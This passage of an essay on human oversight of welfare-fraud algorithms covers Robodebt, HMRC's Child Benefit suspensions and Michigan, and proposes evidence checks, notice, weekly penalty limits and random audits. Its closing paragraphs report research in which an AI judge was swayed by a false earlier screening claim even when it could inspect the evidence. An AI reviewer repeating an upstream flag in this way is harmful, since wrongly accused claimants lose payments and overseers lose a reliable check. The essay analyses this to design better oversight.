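Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that call for human oversight. He argues that most people can't provide the oversight these policies assume. People accept wrong advice from algorithms and override good advice. Police in London, for example, judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. Training doesn't remove this automation bias, and explanations can make people trust a wrong answer more.

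Green also objects that oversight rules make faulty systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. Green replies that if the court didn't trust the score alone, it had little evidence that adding a judge would solve the problem. HMRC offered similar reassurance when it told the auditor that staff had made each Child Benefit suspension manually. Oversight rules also shift blame from the managers who chose the system to the official who signs.

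Before an agency uses a system, Green wants it to justify the system in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to get approval after public review. He doesn't want governments to drop human oversight and leave the decisions to software.

Grimon and Mills' trial partly counters his pessimism, because the professionals in it used a score well in their ordinary work. They had information that the algorithm lacked, understood what went into the score and discussed each case as a team. Most of the officials who handled the flags in Michigan or Telangana had none of these advantages.

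Much of Green's evidence concerns forecasts, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which a judge can't look up. But a payslip can settle whether someone worked in the second week of March, and an official who has it doesn't need to be good at judging algorithms. Green's objection applies more strongly to questions such as whether a claimant meant to deceive.

An article in The Parliament Magazine reports an experiment by its authors in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. But it also cites successes, including child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's mistakes, and concludes that the law should require tests of human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise judges oversight by whether it reduces the frequency and severity of harm. An agency could test its staff by slipping flags it knows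 to be false into the queue and counting how many they reject.

### Evidence, notice and silence

An official can catch a flag's errors only by looking at evidence that doesn't share its weakness. For Robodebt, that evidence was the employer's payroll records for each fortnight. In Britain, it was payroll records showing that a parent supposedly in Spain was working in Leeds. The official should look for evidence that would clear the person, because a second record that only repeats the suspicion adds little.

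The person should also hear about the suspicion before losing any money. California broke this rule completely with its 1.1 million suspensions, and Michigan broke it in substance by sending a questionnaire that didn't reveal what the agency suspected. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) contrasts Robodebt with a Swedish student welfare programme where case officers explained the discrepancy and let people correct wrong information immediately. Centrelink's debt calculations came as printouts full of acronyms. Tribunal members had the skill to decipher them, but tribunals corrected only 0.05% of Robodebt's errors.

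Giving notice before stopping payments lets a dishonest claimant collect a few more. An agency can usually limit this loss by keeping the notice period short, and it can try to recover the money afterwards. The harm is harder to undo when a family misses its rent because the agency wrongly stopped its payments.

Cases where the person doesn't reply are harder. An agency can't always wait for a reply, because anyone could then avoid a penalty by ignoring the letter. But it can treat silence as a reason to investigate further without treating it as proof. Australia's compliance officers did this by writing to the employer when someone hadn't answered. The agency should also check whether its message arrived. Meers and colleagues recommend particular care over this with former customers.

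The consequence of not replying should also match what a missing reply can show. If a current claimant hasn't replied after a notice and a reminder, suspending her payments may be reasonable, because the agency needs to know that she is still entitled and can pay her the arrears later. A missing reply isn't enough to support a fraud finding or an old debt, because it can't prove what happened years ago.

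### Power and time to disagree

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for an effective overseer, drawn from earlier research: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power means being able to change the result, which the head of Michigan's collection unit could not do when callers disputed their debts. Epistemic access means being able to find out what is going on, and the Dutch officials had too little of it. Self-control is hard to maintain at the pace of the Cigna doctor who refused 121,000 claims in two months. Fitting intentions means trying to prevent harm, but HMRC's managers had measures of losses prevented and no targets for how claimants fared.

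Officials are more likely to accept the software's answer if they have to justify only their disagreements with it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that they also document their reasons for agreeing, and form their own view before seeing the software's recommendation. In a fraud case, an official could record from the payslips whether the person had been working, and only then see the software's result.

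It is better to re-examine a sample of the flags that officials accepted, to see whether the evidence supported them, than to require officials to reject a set share of flags. Some official guidance treats constant agreement with the system as a sign that nobody is really deciding, but Green points out that people often override correct advice. An official who has to reject one flag in five may reject the wrong ones.

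*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which deals with policing, argues that real oversight demands the time and expertise that automation was supposed to free up. The conflict is less severe for flags, because officials check only the people flagged. In the example at the start, they examine 28,800 people, and the software clears the other 971,200 by itself. At half an hour a flag, the checks would take about nine staff a year, or less than an hour of work for each eligible person spared a wrongful penalty.

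### A weekly limit, random audits and a stopping point

An agency should issue no more penalties each week than its staff can properly check. Ten officials who each spend 30 hours a week on casework, and half an hour on each flag, can check 600 flags a week. At that rate, HMRC would have needed about 87 officials for the 5,240 enquiries it opened in its busiest week. Robodebt's 20,000 letters a week would have needed more than 330, not counting the time to contact employers. When experienced staff weren't available, HMRC dropped the check instead of opening fewer enquiries. A weekly limit would have forced it to keep the check and reduce the number of enquiries.

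Random audits show how the flags are performing without waiting for complaints. The sample has to include people who never objected, since they made up about 93% of the cases in Michigan. The audit also needs an error limit, agreed in advance, at which someone must stop the penalties. Without one, managers can explain away each bad result.

Such an audit could be small, as HMRC's rollout shows. By mid-September 2025, HMRC had opened about 2,000 enquiries and was about to start opening them faster. Suppose it had picked 200 of these families at random, checked whether each was eligible, and agreed to stop if more than half were. If the early cases resembled the whole rollout, in which 59% proved eligible, the audit would have had about a 99% chance of stopping it. If the rate had been 39%, as in the pilot, the audit would almost certainly have allowed the enquiries to continue.

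Even at two hours a family, the audit would have taken 11 people about a week. Some families would have been slow to reply, so HMRC would have had to keep the weekly number down until it had their answers. But stopping then would have protected almost 22,000 families, most of them eligible, from an immediate suspension. A limit of one half is also lenient for an agency that stops payments before asking any questions.

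### Fresh approval when the process changes

A pilot tests a whole process, including the staff and the letters. If an agency changes one of these, the pilot's results may no longer apply, as HMRC found in its first rollout. The National Audit Office recommends that HMRC reassess the risks, costs and benefits whenever it lacks the staff to run an exercise as planned.

The board that oversees this kind of data sharing now requires agencies to declare any changes once a year. That is an improvement, but HMRC's first rollout did almost all its damage in three months, so an annual declaration could come too late. An agency should get approval before it changes the data, the evidence, the staff or the notice, and then test the new version on a few hundred cases. As part of the approval process, someone should also compare the data received with the data used in the pilot, because an agency can't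 seek approval for a change it hasn't noticed, such as HMRC's longer travel search.

Advice alone is unlikely to prevent wrongful penalties. Meers and colleagues point out that a 2007 Australian government guide had anticipated most of the problems with Robodebt's online system, and the department that ran Robodebt had helped to write it.

### What software could check

Software could carry out several of these rules better than a person, who might skip steps when tired or when told to by a manager under pressure. It can block a debt calculation when only an annual total is available. It can also hold a penalty if a letter has come back undelivered or a completed form is waiting in the office, which would have prevented many of New Zealand's wrongful stops. It can enforce the weekly limit, draw the random sample and halt new penalties when the audit fails.

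Software could probably also do the simplified payroll check that HMRC's temporary staff learned. It could clear the easy cases and leave ambiguous ones, such as possible pensions, to experienced staff.

A human reviewer is harder to replace when the decision depends on a fact that isn't in any database. Australian officers, for example, usually had to talk to job seekers to learn why they had missed a task. A person also has to decide whether a false statement was a lie, and take responsibility for that judgment.

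Case-by-case checks, human or automated, are also unlikely to reveal that a rule is itself wrong, like the one that stopped New Zealand's winter payments. Finding and fixing such a rule requires someone who can question it and has the authority to get it changed.

More capable AI systems could take over some of the work that now needs a person, such as reading a scanned fax or comparing a bank statement with a payslip. But like people, they may be swayed by an earlier judgement. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence itself. An AI system told that a case is "probable fraud" may therefore repeat the mistake of the system that flagged it.

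Hiding the flag from the second system would reduce this risk, but the same research found that suppressing the influence of earlier claims can also remove helpful corrections. An agency would have to test both arrangements on cases whose answers it already knows, and count the false flags that get through and the correct flags that the system drops.
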